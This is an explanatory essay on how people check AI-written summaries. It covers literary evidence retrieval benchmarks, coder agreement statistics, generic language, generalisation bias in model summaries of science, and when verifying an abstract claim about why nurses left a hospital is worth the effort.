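Two tests from 2026 suggest that long texts were still difficult for models. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026) found that none of seven leading models kept a stable understanding of novels beyond 64,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. That is about half the length of a typical book in the two earlier studies. *LongNovel* (2026) describes its test as challenging for current models, and it tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among others. Stronger models have since replaced those two models, so these results may understate what the best models could do by the end of 2026.

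A model that scored highly on such a test could still be poor at judging whether a book grapples with colonialism. *LongNovel* sorts errors in summaries into eight types: names, numbers, relationships, reversed logic, altered events, timing, causes and invented events. None of these types covers a wrong account of a book's themes or tone.

### Finding a quotation for an interpretation

Literary critics routinely back an interpretation with a quotation, which those hired readers found hard to do. For *RELiC*, Thai, Chang and colleagues (2022) collected about 78,000 quotations from critical writing on 79 books. They hid each quotation and had search systems look for it among all the passages of the book, using the critic's surrounding sentences as a guide. In a sample of 200 quotations, 151 supported a claim more general than the quotation itself.

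Keyword search did very badly. For example, one critic writes that Elizabeth Bennet in *Pride and Prejudice* has a moment's "fantasy of possession". The missing quotation is her thought, on seeing Darcy's house, that she "might have been mistress" of it. Keyword search instead picked a line about not being allowed to invite her relatives, because the critic paraphrases that line in the next sentence.

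On average, a system had to choose from almost 4,900 passages. Keyword search ranked the right one first 1.3% of the time, and the best system that Thai and colleagues trained for the task did so 9.4% of the time. They also gave three people with degrees in English literature an easier version, with three passages to choose from. A majority of the three picked the right passage in 93.5% of cases, compared with 67.5% for the best system.

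Models have since improved a great deal. Thai and Iyyer (2025), in *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*, gave models the entire book and asked them to supply the missing quotation. On 292 carefully chosen examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 64.7% of the time. On the 40 examples that a human expert also tried, it scored 62.5% and the expert 55.0%. The gap is only three examples, and there was only one expert, so it doesn't show that the model was better. The model took 45 seconds per example, compared with 12 minutes for the expert.

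The expert and Gemini were probably better at finding evidence than these scores suggest, because an answer counted as right only if it matched the passage the critic had quoted. Thai and Iyyer point out that several passages may plausibly support the same claim. For example, one critic argues that the jury in *Frankenstein* ignores Elizabeth's testimony for Justine, a servant on trial. The critic quoted a passage about Frankenstein's own preoccupation, while the expert and Gemini both chose the sentence describing how the public turned on Justine after Elizabeth spoke.

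A reviewer can therefore get an apt quotation for an interpretation in under a minute, but the quotation shows only that one passage fits it. Twelve of the forty nurses criticised managers, so a good model could easily find five strong quotations for Claim C among those twelve, whether or not the claim is right.

### Reading five interviews out of forty

Suppose that a reviewer has time to read only five of the forty transcripts. Eight nurses said they trusted their managers, which counts against Claim C. If the reviewer picks the five transcripts at random, the chance of missing all eight nurses is

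(32/40) × (31/39) × (30/38) × (29/37) × (28/36) ≈ 0.31.

So nearly a third of such reviewers would see no sign that any nurse trusted her manager. Reading ten transcripts would lower the chance of this to about 8%, and getting it below 5% would take twelve.

Rarer evidence is much easier to miss. If only two nurses had said they trusted their managers, a reviewer who read five transcripts would have about a 76% chance of missing both. The reviewer would have to read 31 of the forty to bring that chance below 5%.

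These figures assume that the passages are chosen at random. A reviewer who reads only the passages the model picked as support may never come across any of the eight nurses, however many passages there are. If the model linked one quotation from each of the twelve critics, the reviewer would read more than twice as much as with five quotations and might still see only one side.

Suppose the reviewer finds a nurse who trusted her manager. That refutes "all the nurses had lost trust", but not "mainly". Even if all eight nurses trusted their managers, the other 32 could still include the 21 needed for a majority. One clear counterexample is usually enough to refute a concrete claim, but it only makes Claim C somewhat less likely.

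A random sample is more useful if the reviewer counts reasons for leaving instead of looking for a counterexample. If 21 nurses had left mainly because they had lost trust, the chance that five random transcripts would include none of them would be less than 2%. So if all five nurses in the sample left mainly for other reasons, that is strong evidence against Claim C. This works only if the reviewer can tell from each transcript why the nurse left. It doesn't work with five passages chosen by the model, because they don't show how common the complaint was.

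## Why careful checkers disagree about interpretive claims

Two reviewers can read all forty interviews in full, without missing a passage, and still give opposite verdicts on Claim C, that staff left mainly because they had lost trust in management. The claim doesn't specify how many nurses, or how much distrust, would be enough to make it true.

### Claim C, word by word

Suppose the hospital goes back to the forty nurses and gets full, honest answers. Eighteen give distrust of managers as their main reason for leaving, nine give night shifts, and the other thirteen give eleven different reasons. Of the eighteen, eleven once trusted their managers and seven never did. Of those eleven, seven came to doubt that their managers could run a ward, and four came to doubt the managers' honesty. Another twenty nurses left without giving an interview.

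| How a checker might read Claim C | What the answers show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust was the most common chief reason | 18 nurses, against 9 for night shifts | True |
| Distrust was the chief reason for most of the forty | 18 nurses, when a majority is 21 | False |
| The most common chief reason was *losing* trust, so nurses who never had any don't count | 11 nurses, against 9 | True, narrowly |
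| The most common chief reason was losing trust in managers' *honesty* | 4 nurses, against 9 | False |
| Distrust was the most common chief reason among all *staff* who left | No answers from 20 of the 60 | Unknown |

More interviews would settle only the last reading. On the other four, the checkers have all the facts but still disagree because they interpret "mainly", "lost" and "trust" differently.

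The nurses' reasons would also be less tidy than the table makes them look. A nurse might say, "I'd have put up with the nights for a manager I believed in." One checker counts her under night shifts, because she couldn't stand the shifts. Another counts her under distrust, because she would have stayed if she had trusted her manager. People ordinarily use the word "because" for both kinds of reason.

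### Manifest and latent content

Researchers who do content analysis, which means sorting texts into categories and counting them, have long faced this problem. They call content *manifest* if it is on the surface of a text and *latent* if a coder has to infer it. For example, a mention of night shifts is manifest, but a loss of trust is usually latent unless the nurse says it outright.

In a 1999 essay, Potter and Levine-Donnerstein divided latent content further, into pattern and projective content. With pattern content, coders look for a combination of cues in the text, such as a nurse no longer reporting problems, avoiding meetings and asking for a transfer. With projective content, they rely more on their own understanding of people, for example when deciding whether a remark is bitter or just tired. Potter and Levine-Donnerstein argued that researchers should show validity (that the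 coding captures what it is meant to) and reliability (that coders get the same results) differently for each kind of content.

Two coders who disagree about projective content may both have followed the instructions, whereas a disagreement about manifest content usually means that one of them made a mistake, such as overlooking "the late rota".

Some researchers avoid the difficulty by coding only what people say, without looking for hidden meanings. *Do Children Think it is Important to Predict Learning and Behaviour Problems* did this with children's short answers. The hospital could do the same, but counts like Claim B, that 23 of forty mentioned night shifts, would not explain why the nurses left.

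### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose that two checkers go through the forty original transcripts and mark whether each nurse had lost trust in her managers.

| | Checker 2: lost trust | Checker 2: did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker 1: lost trust** | 6 | 6 |
| **Checker 1: did not** | 4 | 24 |

They agree on 30 of the 40 nurses, or 75%. But both of them mostly answer "did not", so they would often agree even if they marked the transcripts at random. Checker 1 answers "lost trust" 30% of the time and checker 2 does so 25% of the time. By chance, both would answer "lost trust" for 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of nurses and "did not" for 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%, which makes 60% in total. Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for two coders, measures how far the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, exceeds the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

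κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Under a common guide, values from 0.21 to 0.40 count as fair, 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial.

Kappa depends heavily on how common a category is. Suppose each checker lists 23 nurses who mention night shifts, and 22 of them are on both lists. The checkers agree on 38 of the 40 transcripts, and kappa is 0.90. If each checker instead lists two nurses who felt betrayed, and only one is on both lists, they still agree on 38 of the 40 transcripts, but kappa is 0.47.

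This makes published figures hard to compare. In *Nomothetic and idiographic determinants of dietary lapses and adherence*, two coders first decided how many separate points each of 5,190 written answers contained, which takes some interpretation, and then sorted the points into categories. Kappa was 0.47 for the first task and 0.88 for the second. But the counts of disagreements imply that the coders agreed on about 92% of the answers in the first task and only about 87% of the points in the second. (Kappa can't be higher than raw agreement, so one of the figures for the second task must be slightly off.) Kappa was probably low for the first task largely because most answers contained just one point.

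Ambiguity seems to have caused the disagreement in *Difficulties implementing a mental health guideline*, for which two psychologists coded interviews. Their overall kappa was 0.72, but for the role of emotion it was 0.37. Many interviewees thought the question was about emotions during the treatment, but the researchers wanted to know whether emotions affected its introduction. Neither study compared manifest with latent content directly, so they don't show how much agreement falls when coders have to infer more.

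A broad category isn't necessarily hard to agree on. *Tied together like a woven hat*, a study of sobriety among Alaska Natives, required a kappa of at least 0.90 for its 25 broad categories but only 0.60 for its 220 narrower ones. Insisting on very high reliability can reduce validity, which is why the study set no higher thresholds. The two checkers at the hospital could reach near-perfect agreement by counting only nurses who used the words "lost trust", but they would miss the nurse who said she had stopped reporting things.

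### Medical experts with the same evidence

In *Decide less, communicate more*, five clinical experts judged health claims from Reddit posts. They all had the same ten summaries of clinical trials for each claim, and during each round they met to discuss their disagreements and refine the guidelines. In the final round, which covered five claims, agreement (kappa) was 0.71 on whether a trial had tested the relevant treatment, 0.20 on whether it had measured the relevant outcome, and 0.12 on whether the trials together supported the claim. When the experts could use their own clinical knowledge, kappa was −0.18, worse than chance.

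The kappa of 0.12 exaggerates the disagreement. Twenty of the 25 verdicts were that none of the ten trials was relevant, so two experts answering at random in those proportions would match at least 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). All the experts gave this verdict on three of the five claims. The ten verdicts on the other two claims were split evenly between "no relevant trials" and other answers. The exact kappa means little with so few claims, but on those two the experts disagreed about whether any of the trials was relevant.

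Some of the disagreement was about how bad an error was. One post suggested that pineapple juice was good for sinus problems. If the writer meant it would work within days, the claim is false. One expert could call that a minor inaccuracy because the juice may help slowly, while another could call it seriously misleading because people may rely on it as a quick fix. The experts also differed over whether to mark a claim down for resting on a false premise. Their written explanations were often similar, and they often accepted each other's reasoning even when they chose different labels.

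### Sentences that people accept easily and read strongly

A *generic* is a general statement about a group without a word such as "some", "most" or "all", for example "nurses distrust managers". No fixed percentage makes a generic true. *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) points out that people accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes do. People also accept "ducks lay eggs" but reject "ducks are female", although more ducks are female than lay eggs.

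In a 2010 experiment with invented animals, Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman tested how people use generics. Some participants read that "lorches have purple feathers" and estimated how many lorches had them. Their average answer was about 95%. Others learned the percentage, which ranged from 10% to 90%, and said whether the generic was true. The percentages at which they accepted it averaged about 70%, and some accepted it at 10%. In four studies with 665 participants, Cella and colleagues found an equally large gap between estimates and accepted percentages for invented groups of people.

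If the twelve nurses who criticised managers all distrusted them, that would be 30% of the forty. A checker might accept "nurses distrust managers" on that evidence, and a hospital director might then take the approved sentence to mean that nearly every nurse does, and both readings are normal English.

Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal, in *Asymmetry Effects in Generic and Quantified Generalizations*, object that the 2010 method overstates the percentage people need to accept a sentence. Someone who accepts "at least one lorch has purple feathers" at every percentage tested would average 50%, though one lorch is enough. They instead asked people for the lowest percentage that would make a sentence true. In their first study, people who read sentences with "most", "some", "usually" and "typically" inferred percentages roughly ten points above this minimum. For generics about harmless features,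 the gap was too small to be statistically reliable, but a second study found a reliable gap for dangerous features. Changing the summary to "most nurses distrust managers" may therefore still leave the director with an inflated figure, while "twelve of forty" would not.

Earlier research also suggested that people need less evidence to accept a generic statement about something dangerous. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, found this effect but concluded that it may be smaller than researchers had thought.

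### Over-generalised summaries of science

Language models often write generics where their sources report limited findings. Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for summaries that introduced a generic, moved a result from past to present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. GPT and DeepSeek summaries of medical articles had almost five times the odds of containing such a generalisation as expert-written summaries of the same articles. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds. Summaries from Claude models did not differ reliably from the originals. All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them.

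In one trial, two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled young people's blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. A model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". The summary left out the doses and the time limit and added a claim of safety, which the trial's quoted conclusion doesn't mention. Other cases are much milder. One counted only because a model changed the tense. The trial reported that caffeinated coffee "did not" cause significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat, and the model wrote that it "does not".

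The coders agreed well, with kappas from 0.79 to 0.95, because they coded manifest features such as tense and missing quantities. They didn't try to judge whether a generalisation was justified, which is a latent question. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that many generalisations are justified, but argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get one with the same scope as the original.

Grawitch replies in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper, that researchers generalise much further in discussion sections, and that readers expect a summary to explain what the results mean. On this view, the study measures how closely models keep to a text's wording, which doesn't separate exaggeration from fair inference. He also tried the study's prompts on two newer models, using a single paper, and didn't reliably see the problem, though he calls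 this test anecdotal.

The objection is convincing for the coffee sentence but not for the word "safe". It also doesn't fully explain why the experts generalised so much less than the models, since the experts were writing summaries too. However, the experts were writing for clinicians and may have been unusually careful.

### Vaguer claims are safer but harder to catch out

Leaving out the details of the dulaglutide trial made the claim broader and more likely to be wrong, but leaving out detail can also make a claim less likely to be wrong. For example, "born in 1897" is less likely to be wrong than "born on 24 July 1897".

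*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) describes selective abstraction, a method that makes models more reliable by replacing uncertain claims with vaguer ones. A model writes an answer, splits it into atomic claims and states its confidence in each. If its confidence in a claim is below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions, scores those too, and keeps the most specific one above the threshold. If none qualifies, it drops the claim. It then combines the remaining claims into a new text. Suppose the threshold is 85% and the model is 60% confident of Amelia Earhart's full date of birth, 80% confident of the month and year, and 95% confident of the year. It would write only that she was born in 1897.

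Goren and colleagues measured *risk*, the share of claims that an automated checker could not support from Wikipedia, and *coverage*, the share of the original information that remained. They counted a claim as carrying more information the more possibilities it ruled out. Across five models and two sets of factual questions, selective abstraction gave a better trade-off between risk and coverage than seven alternatives. On a combined score, it beat deleting doubtful claims by up to 36%.

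A year of birth stays easy to check when it is made vaguer, but an interpretation can become harder to check. A model with low confidence in Claim C might weaken it to "distrust of management contributed to some nurses' decisions to leave" and then to "some nurses were unhappy with management". Refuting Claim C could take as few as twenty interviews, but refuting either of these would take all forty, and the second would be true of almost any hospital. Risk would fall with each step, and coverage would reflect the lost information, but neither measures how much work a person must do to find an error.

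In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) tested how people respond to vaguer text. They gave 148 IBM employees AI-written biographies in which an average of 43% of the facts were wrong. Some participants saw the original text, and others saw it with either the false parts or the correct parts highlighted. For the rest, the researchers either removed the false parts or made them vague, changing "moving to Paris in 1950" to "moving to another country in the 1950s". Participants then judged whether a specific statement about the person was correct, and they could follow a link to Wikipedia.

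| Version of the biography | Trust in the system (1 to 5) | Statements judged correctly | Followed the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| False parts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| Correct parts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| False parts removed | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| False parts made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

Removing the false parts or making them vague increased trust compared with the other three versions. It also led to better judgements than highlighting the false parts did, but its advantage over the original text wasn't statistically reliable. The differences in how often people followed the link weren't statistically reliable either.

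The extra trust was deserved, because Do and Geyer knew which facts were wrong and corrected the vague versions by hand. A working system would have to estimate which facts were wrong, and would sometimes leave errors in or blur facts that were right. Someone who catches a wrong date in the original biography has reason to doubt the rest. The vague version removes both the date and that warning sign, even though the model that wrote the text is just as unreliable. Do and Geyer say their findings don't apply to high-stakes decisions for which human oversight is essential.

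### Recording more than one reading

When two checkers disagree, the right response depends on the cause. If one missed a passage, the other can point it out. If they interpret a word such as "mainly" differently, they can reword the claim. But they may know the same passages, agree on the wording, and still differ over whether a nurse who stopped reporting things had lost trust in her manager. Giving the hospital a single verdict would then hide a doubt it should know about.

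The two psychologists in the guideline study disagreed on 41 of 220 scores and discussed each disagreement until they reached a consensus. This gives researchers one set of scores to work with, but a consensus score doesn't show whether the psychologists initially disagreed. By contrast, *Decide less, communicate more* recommends reporting the range of expert views on medical claims instead of forcing them into one label.

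Allowing a range of readings could become an excuse for never rejecting a claim, since someone can usually find a reading that makes a vague claim true. To prevent this, checkers can require anyone who proposes a reading to state it and show which passages support it.

A range can also settle a claim. In the kappa example, both checkers marked the same six nurses as having lost trust, and between them they marked sixteen in all. The hospital could report that between six and sixteen of the forty had lost trust, depending on how much a checker reads into their remarks. Even sixteen is short of the twenty-one needed for a majority. On this evidence, both checkers can reject the claim that most of the nurses left because they had lost trust, without agreeing on the doubtful cases.

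## When people check a claim and when they go by plausibility

The checkers in the hospital example read all forty interviews, but most people who receive an AI summary have to decide whether to check a claim at all, and often they don't check it. Skipping a check can be sensible, depending on how likely the claim is to be wrong, how much harm an error would do, and how much work it would take to find one.

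### What a check is worth

Checking a claim pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the claim is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss that catching it would prevent, and *c* is the time and effort the check takes.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Claim A, about the nurse who resigned in March, has a 5% chance of being wrong, and that an error would cost the hospital 200. A check costs 2 and, if the claim is wrong, would reveal the error 95% of the time. The check is worth 0.05 × 0.95 × 200 = 9.5, well above its cost.

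Suppose that Claim C, that staff left mainly because they had lost trust in management, has the same chance of being wrong and would do the same damage if it were. Checking it takes 20 units of time, because someone has to read every transcript, and would catch an existing error only 40% of the time. The check is worth 0.05 × 0.40 × 200 = 4, which is less than the 20 it takes, so a reader who wants to spend their time well will leave Claim C unchecked.

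But Claim C is probably riskier than Claim A. The check would just break even if Claim C's chance of error were 25%, or if an error cost 1,000, which could easily happen if the hospital were about to replace its ward managers because of the summary. Otherwise, a more reliable check wouldn't be enough unless it were also cheaper, because even one that revealed every error would be worth only 10.

The formula leaves out false alarms. People who look up a date rarely reject a correct one, but a checker can easily reject a correct interpretation. If checkers rejected 10% of correct claims like Claim C, with a loss of 30 each time, the expected loss would be 0.95 × 0.10 × 30 = 2.85, which would cancel most of the 4 that the check was worth.

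Readers also have to guess how often a model is wrong, and their experience with abstract claims can mislead them. Suppose someone checks 100 claims like Claim A and 100 like Claim C, and five in each group are wrong. They will find about five errors in the first group but only two in the second. They may conclude that the model is better at interpretation than at dates, and check its interpretations even less.

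Better models also make checking details less worthwhile. If the chance of error in Claim A fell from 5% to 1%, the check would be worth 1.9, slightly less than the effort it takes.

### Mazes, birthplaces and film reviews

Hardly anyone does this arithmetic, but people's behaviour roughly follows it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI suggested one. In the main experiments, its suggestion was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

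In the largest mazes, people who saw a highlighted route accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who didn't, but the route made no reliable difference in small and medium-sized mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain that a highlighted route saves a lot of work only when the maze is hard to solve without it.

Some participants got the route in words ("left, up, right, up"), which contained the same information as a highlighted route but took more effort to follow. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people with highlighted routes, and did no better than people with no route. In another experiment, raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents made people accept fewer wrong suggestions.

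These experiments varied how hard it was to check an answer and the reward for getting it right, but a participant who followed the route carefully could always tell whether it crossed a wall. A reviewer may read Claim C carefully and still not know whether it is right. People therefore have less reason to check an abstract claim than a route through a large maze, because the effort may not produce an answer.

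Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an AI's explanation helps people make better decisions only if it lets them verify the answer. In one of their examples, an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that gives his birthplace. If the source is trustworthy, that sentence is enough to verify the answer. In another, an AI says that a film review is positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. A reader who looks only at the highlighted words will accept the wrong answer.

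Fok and Weld also collected 29 results from earlier studies of people making decisions with AI advice and explanations. In five of them, the explanations clearly helped people and AI together do better than either alone. These were also the only five in which Fok and Weld judged that the explanations let people check the AI's advice. They made that judgement when the studies' results were already known, which makes the match less convincing.

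In one of their thought experiments, a person has to find the nearest of a maze's three exits. An AI picks an exit and draws a route to it. Fok and Weld predict that this won't help much, because the person still has to work out the distances to the other two. Drawing the shortest route to each exit would help. The word "mainly" in Claim C poses the same problem, because a checker also needs to see the evidence for night shifts, pay and everything else.

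Fok and Weld also argue that relying on AI isn't inappropriate just because the answer turned out to be wrong. They would ask whether the person had good reason to expect the AI's answer to be better than their own. By that standard, a reader who skips the check on Claim C may be acting sensibly. But if the hospital accepts twenty such claims a year, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, it will accept about one false explanation a year.

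### Going by the gist

People who skip a check usually still ask themselves whether the claim sounds right. If they have read the source, they compare the claim with what they remember of it. According to fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, people store both the exact form of what they read and its *gist*, or general meaning, and the exact form fades sooner.

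*Linear Spatial–Numeric Associations Aid Memory for Single Numbers* illustrates this with a farmer who has 5 sheep, 11 cows and 3 dogs. People soon forget the numbers but remember for longer that the farmer has more cows than dogs. Similarly, someone who read the exit interviews a month ago may remember that many nurses complained about night shifts, but not whether the nurse in interview 12 resigned in March or April.

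Gist helps people judge a general claim, but it can also make them too ready to accept one. *The impact of implicit scalar alternatives on the products of language comprehension* describes how people think they recognise sentences they never saw because the meaning fits what they read. If a reader remembers that "nurses were unhappy with managers", then "staff had lost trust in management" may feel familiar, even if hardly any nurse said it. The research concerns memory for sentences, so applying it to the checking of AI summaries is an extrapolation.

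A reviewer who hasn't read the interviews has no gist of them, so they can compare Claim C only with what they know about hospitals or workplaces in general. Employees often do leave because of bad managers, so the claim sounds right. That makes it a reasonable guess about any hospital, but gives the reviewer little evidence that it's true of these forty nurses.

Plausibility is even less useful for judging Claim A, because April sounds as likely as March. But a reviewer who doubts the month can look it up.

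### Are concrete statements more believable?

Some psychological research seems to suggest that readers should be less likely to accept abstract claims. Hansen and Wänke (2010) asked 46 people to rate how true trivia statements were. They rated "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson" as truer than the more abstract "The play Miss Sara Sampson is by the poet C. Dickens". (Both are false, since Gotthold Ephraim Lessing wrote the play.) Across all the statements, the more concrete wording had a medium-sized advantage (Cohen's *d*z = 0.48).

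The effect was close to zero in larger studies. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019), in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, repeated the experiment with advice from the original researchers and published their plan in advance. They found an effect of 0.08 among 246 students in Britain and the United States, and 0.11 among 220 people online. Both confidence intervals included zero. If concrete wording makes statements more believable, it does so only slightly.

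The experiments also used "concrete" in a different sense. "Wrote" counts as more concrete than "is by" because it describes an action that people can picture. But both sentences make the same claim about one play, and a single encyclopedia entry can refute either. The difference between Claim A and Claim C is much bigger, because they differ in content and in how much evidence they need.

*When it pays to be clear* (Van Horen, Wänke and Mussweiler, 2023) found that people who felt uncertain were more attracted to products with concrete advertisements. The study was about product appeal, so it doesn't show that uncertain reviewers would believe concrete claims more readily.

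An error in an abstract claim can survive more easily than one in a concrete claim, even if readers find the abstract claim less convincing at first. A reader might believe Claim A at once and still find the mistake a minute later by opening interview 12, but doubt Claim C and let it stand because resolving those doubts would take all afternoon. None of this gives a reason to think that people find abstract claims more believable than concrete ones.

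### What people do in practice

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey in which 38% of the 187 users who answered said they always checked a language model's output, 51% said they checked selectively, and 11% said they never did. The survey ran from December 2024 to January 2025, and most of these users lived in Germany or Switzerland.

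The 38% is probably too high, because some people who said they always checked also admitted accepting AI-written summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues also cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

One respondent described a rule much like the formula above. They were more likely to check when an error would do more harm, when the answer seemed illogical, and when they couldn't judge it from their own knowledge. Others went by instinct and checked only answers that seemed strange. That catches absurd errors, but it can miss a wrong explanation of why nurses resigned, because the explanation may sound plausible.

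People behave similarly when researchers watch them work. For *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible* (2026), Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha observed 16 academic researchers as they thought aloud while using a language model for their own research for half an hour. The participants didn't know in advance that the study was about checking. Those who asked for summaries of familiar papers checked some of the claims, but those who asked about unfamiliar papers often accepted the summary unchecked. The people who most needed to check were the least likely to do it, perhaps because they couldn't compare the summary with what they already knew and would have had to read the paper.

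Six of the 16 participants noticed inaccuracies and let them pass. One saw that a summary named the wrong version of GPT-4 and decided it didn't matter, but did check where a paper's data came from because that was central to the task. Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for their own work. Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that some researchers may never reach that point.

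Even people who were willing to check had trouble finding the passage when the model had reworded its source. One searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found nothing, then deleted "theory" and found the passage. Others couldn't find theirs because the wording had changed too much or they couldn't remember it exactly.

A successful check can also make people less careful. One participant checked a quotation because earlier ones had been inaccurate, found it was genuine, and didn't check the next two. Reviewers may do the same with a summary that mixes details and interpretations. After confirming the month in Claim A and the count in Claim B, they may feel they have checked the summary and accept Claim C too.

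The think-aloud study probably missed many cases where participants skipped a check, because people don't mention decisions they make without thinking. The participants also used tools such as ChatGPT-4o, which newer models have replaced. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but people would then have less reason to look for the ones that remain.

People sometimes stop checking early even when researchers have told them to check. For *VArify* (2026), Lee, Lam and colleagues gave five graduate students a chatbot that answered questions about food and disease, with tables showing the evidence it had retrieved. The students knew the answers might contain errors. The researchers had planted some, for example by making the system confuse chemicals linked to more of a disease with chemicals linked to less of it.

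Three of the students said they read the chatbot's answer first, and one of them then searched the tables for evidence that supported it. Another checked "a couple of strings of information" before deciding that the answer looked right. A food science student skipped the check when an answer matched her expectations, and a computer science student accepted answers that "looked generic enough".

This last remark makes some sense, since vague claims are more often true. But a planted error could make a harmful food look helpful, and the answer would be just as generic as the correct one. The study had only five participants, three of them from outside food science, so it can't show how common these habits are.

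People may also think of checking as something for simple facts. For *What do people want to fact-check?* (2026), Ghafouri, Sallami and colleagues asked 457 people to give an AI fact-checker statements they were unsure about. Of the 2,473 statements, 72% were simple descriptions and only 12% were about causes. The AI did the checking, so the effort involved can't easily explain the difference. But people may also come across fewer causal claims, or have fewer doubts about them.

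They also did not avoid statements that are impossible to check. About 21% were moral judgements, predictions or other statements that no evidence could settle. An AI model assigned all these labels without human review, so the percentages are approximate.

### When the reader knows the source

Some readers can check an abstract claim more easily than a concrete one. The ward sister who sat through all forty interviews would probably have to look up the month in which one nurse resigned, but could say at once whether the nurses had mostly talked about distrust. Suppose considering Claim C takes her 1 unit of effort and she would notice an error 70% of the time. Her check is worth 0.05 × 0.70 × 200 = 7 units, well above the effort it takes.

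Research on gist memory supports this. So does the example of the novel reader, who could judge abstract claims immediately but struggled to prove them. The researchers in the think-aloud study also became suspicious when a summary clashed with what they knew about a paper.

Knowledge can also make people less careful. Some participants in the think-aloud study accepted answers because they recognised the authors or ideas in them, although recognising an idea doesn't show that a particular source supports it. One participant was happy to build on a suggestion about "intersectionality" because she already knew the concept.

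The ward sister's own knowledge may also be a problem. She has worked with these managers and talked to nurses outside the interviews. The hospital asked whether the interviews support the summary, but when she rejects Claim C, she may be judging why nurses really left. That judgment may be more useful than a check against the transcripts, though it doesn't answer the hospital's question. It may also be biased if she likes the managers.

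### When the reader has not read the source

A reviewer who has only the summary can start by asking whether a rival claim would have sounded equally convincing. For example, "Staff left mainly because of night shifts" is at least as plausible as Claim C. If the reviewer would have accepted either one, Claim C's plausibility is no reason to prefer it.

A partial check may be worth doing even when a full one isn't. If reading all forty transcripts takes 20 units of effort, reading five takes about 2.5. Suppose five transcripts chosen at random would reveal an error in Claim C 30% of the time. That check is worth 0.05 × 0.30 × 200 = 3, slightly more than the effort it takes, whereas the full check takes five times as much effort as it is worth. The reviewer would still miss most errors, so they should record that they read five transcripts, not that they verified the claim.

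Reading only the passages that the model has linked takes even less work, but the reviewer can't tell what the model left out. Lee and colleagues found this limit in a second study, where six food science researchers could not verify information that was missing from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge.

When a decision depends on the interpretation, an error may be serious enough to justify the full check. The hospital could pay someone to read the transcripts, or ask the ward sister to judge the claim and then have someone else look for passages that support or contradict her judgment. If the hospital does neither, it can still use Claim C as a suggestion about what to investigate, but it shouldn't replace its managers on that basis.

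## Reviewing and correcting AI summaries at work

Suppose the hospital pays someone to read the forty transcripts, and this reviewer concludes that Claims A and C are both wrong. The nurse in interview 12 resigned in April, so the reviewer fixes Claim A by changing "March" to "April". Claim C, that staff left mainly because they had lost trust in management, is harder to fix. The reviewer knows that the interviews don't support it, but still doesn't know why the nurses left, and so can't write a correct replacement.

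### Correcting a date and correcting an explanation

The source line that shows "March" is wrong also gives the correct month. After changing it, the reviewer only has to look for other sentences that depend on the date, such as a count of first-quarter resignations.

With Claim C, the reviewer may be tempted to blame night shifts instead, because more nurses mentioned night shifts than criticised managers. The new explanation needs the same check as the old one but is less likely to get it, because the summary now counts as reviewed.

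The reviewer could instead weaken the claim to say that distrust "contributed to" some resignations. A reviewer with a deadline will usually do this because it takes a minute, whereas rereading forty transcripts to establish each nurse's main reason would take twenty hours at half an hour each.

In the summary's edit history, changing "mainly" to "partly" looks as minor as changing "March" to "April". A manager who judges the model by counting edits would count the two equally, even though the first replaced the summary's main finding and the second only corrected a date.

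Changing the sentence may not be enough either. If the model wrote the rest of the summary to support Claim C, it will have picked quotations from angry nurses and put them near the top. Those quotations will still suggest that managers were to blame after the reviewer deletes the claim.

### Working out what counts

To reread the transcripts properly, the reviewer needs a rule for what counts as lost trust, but may not be able to write a good one in advance. Researchers who analyse interviews often develop their categories as they read, just as the medical experts judging Reddit posts refined their guidelines as they went. Suppose the reviewer starts by counting only nurses who say outright that they stopped trusting a manager. Then, in interview 17, a nurse says, "in the end I stopped reporting things". If the reviewer decides this counts, they have to recheck the first sixteen interviews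 for similar remarks they passed over.

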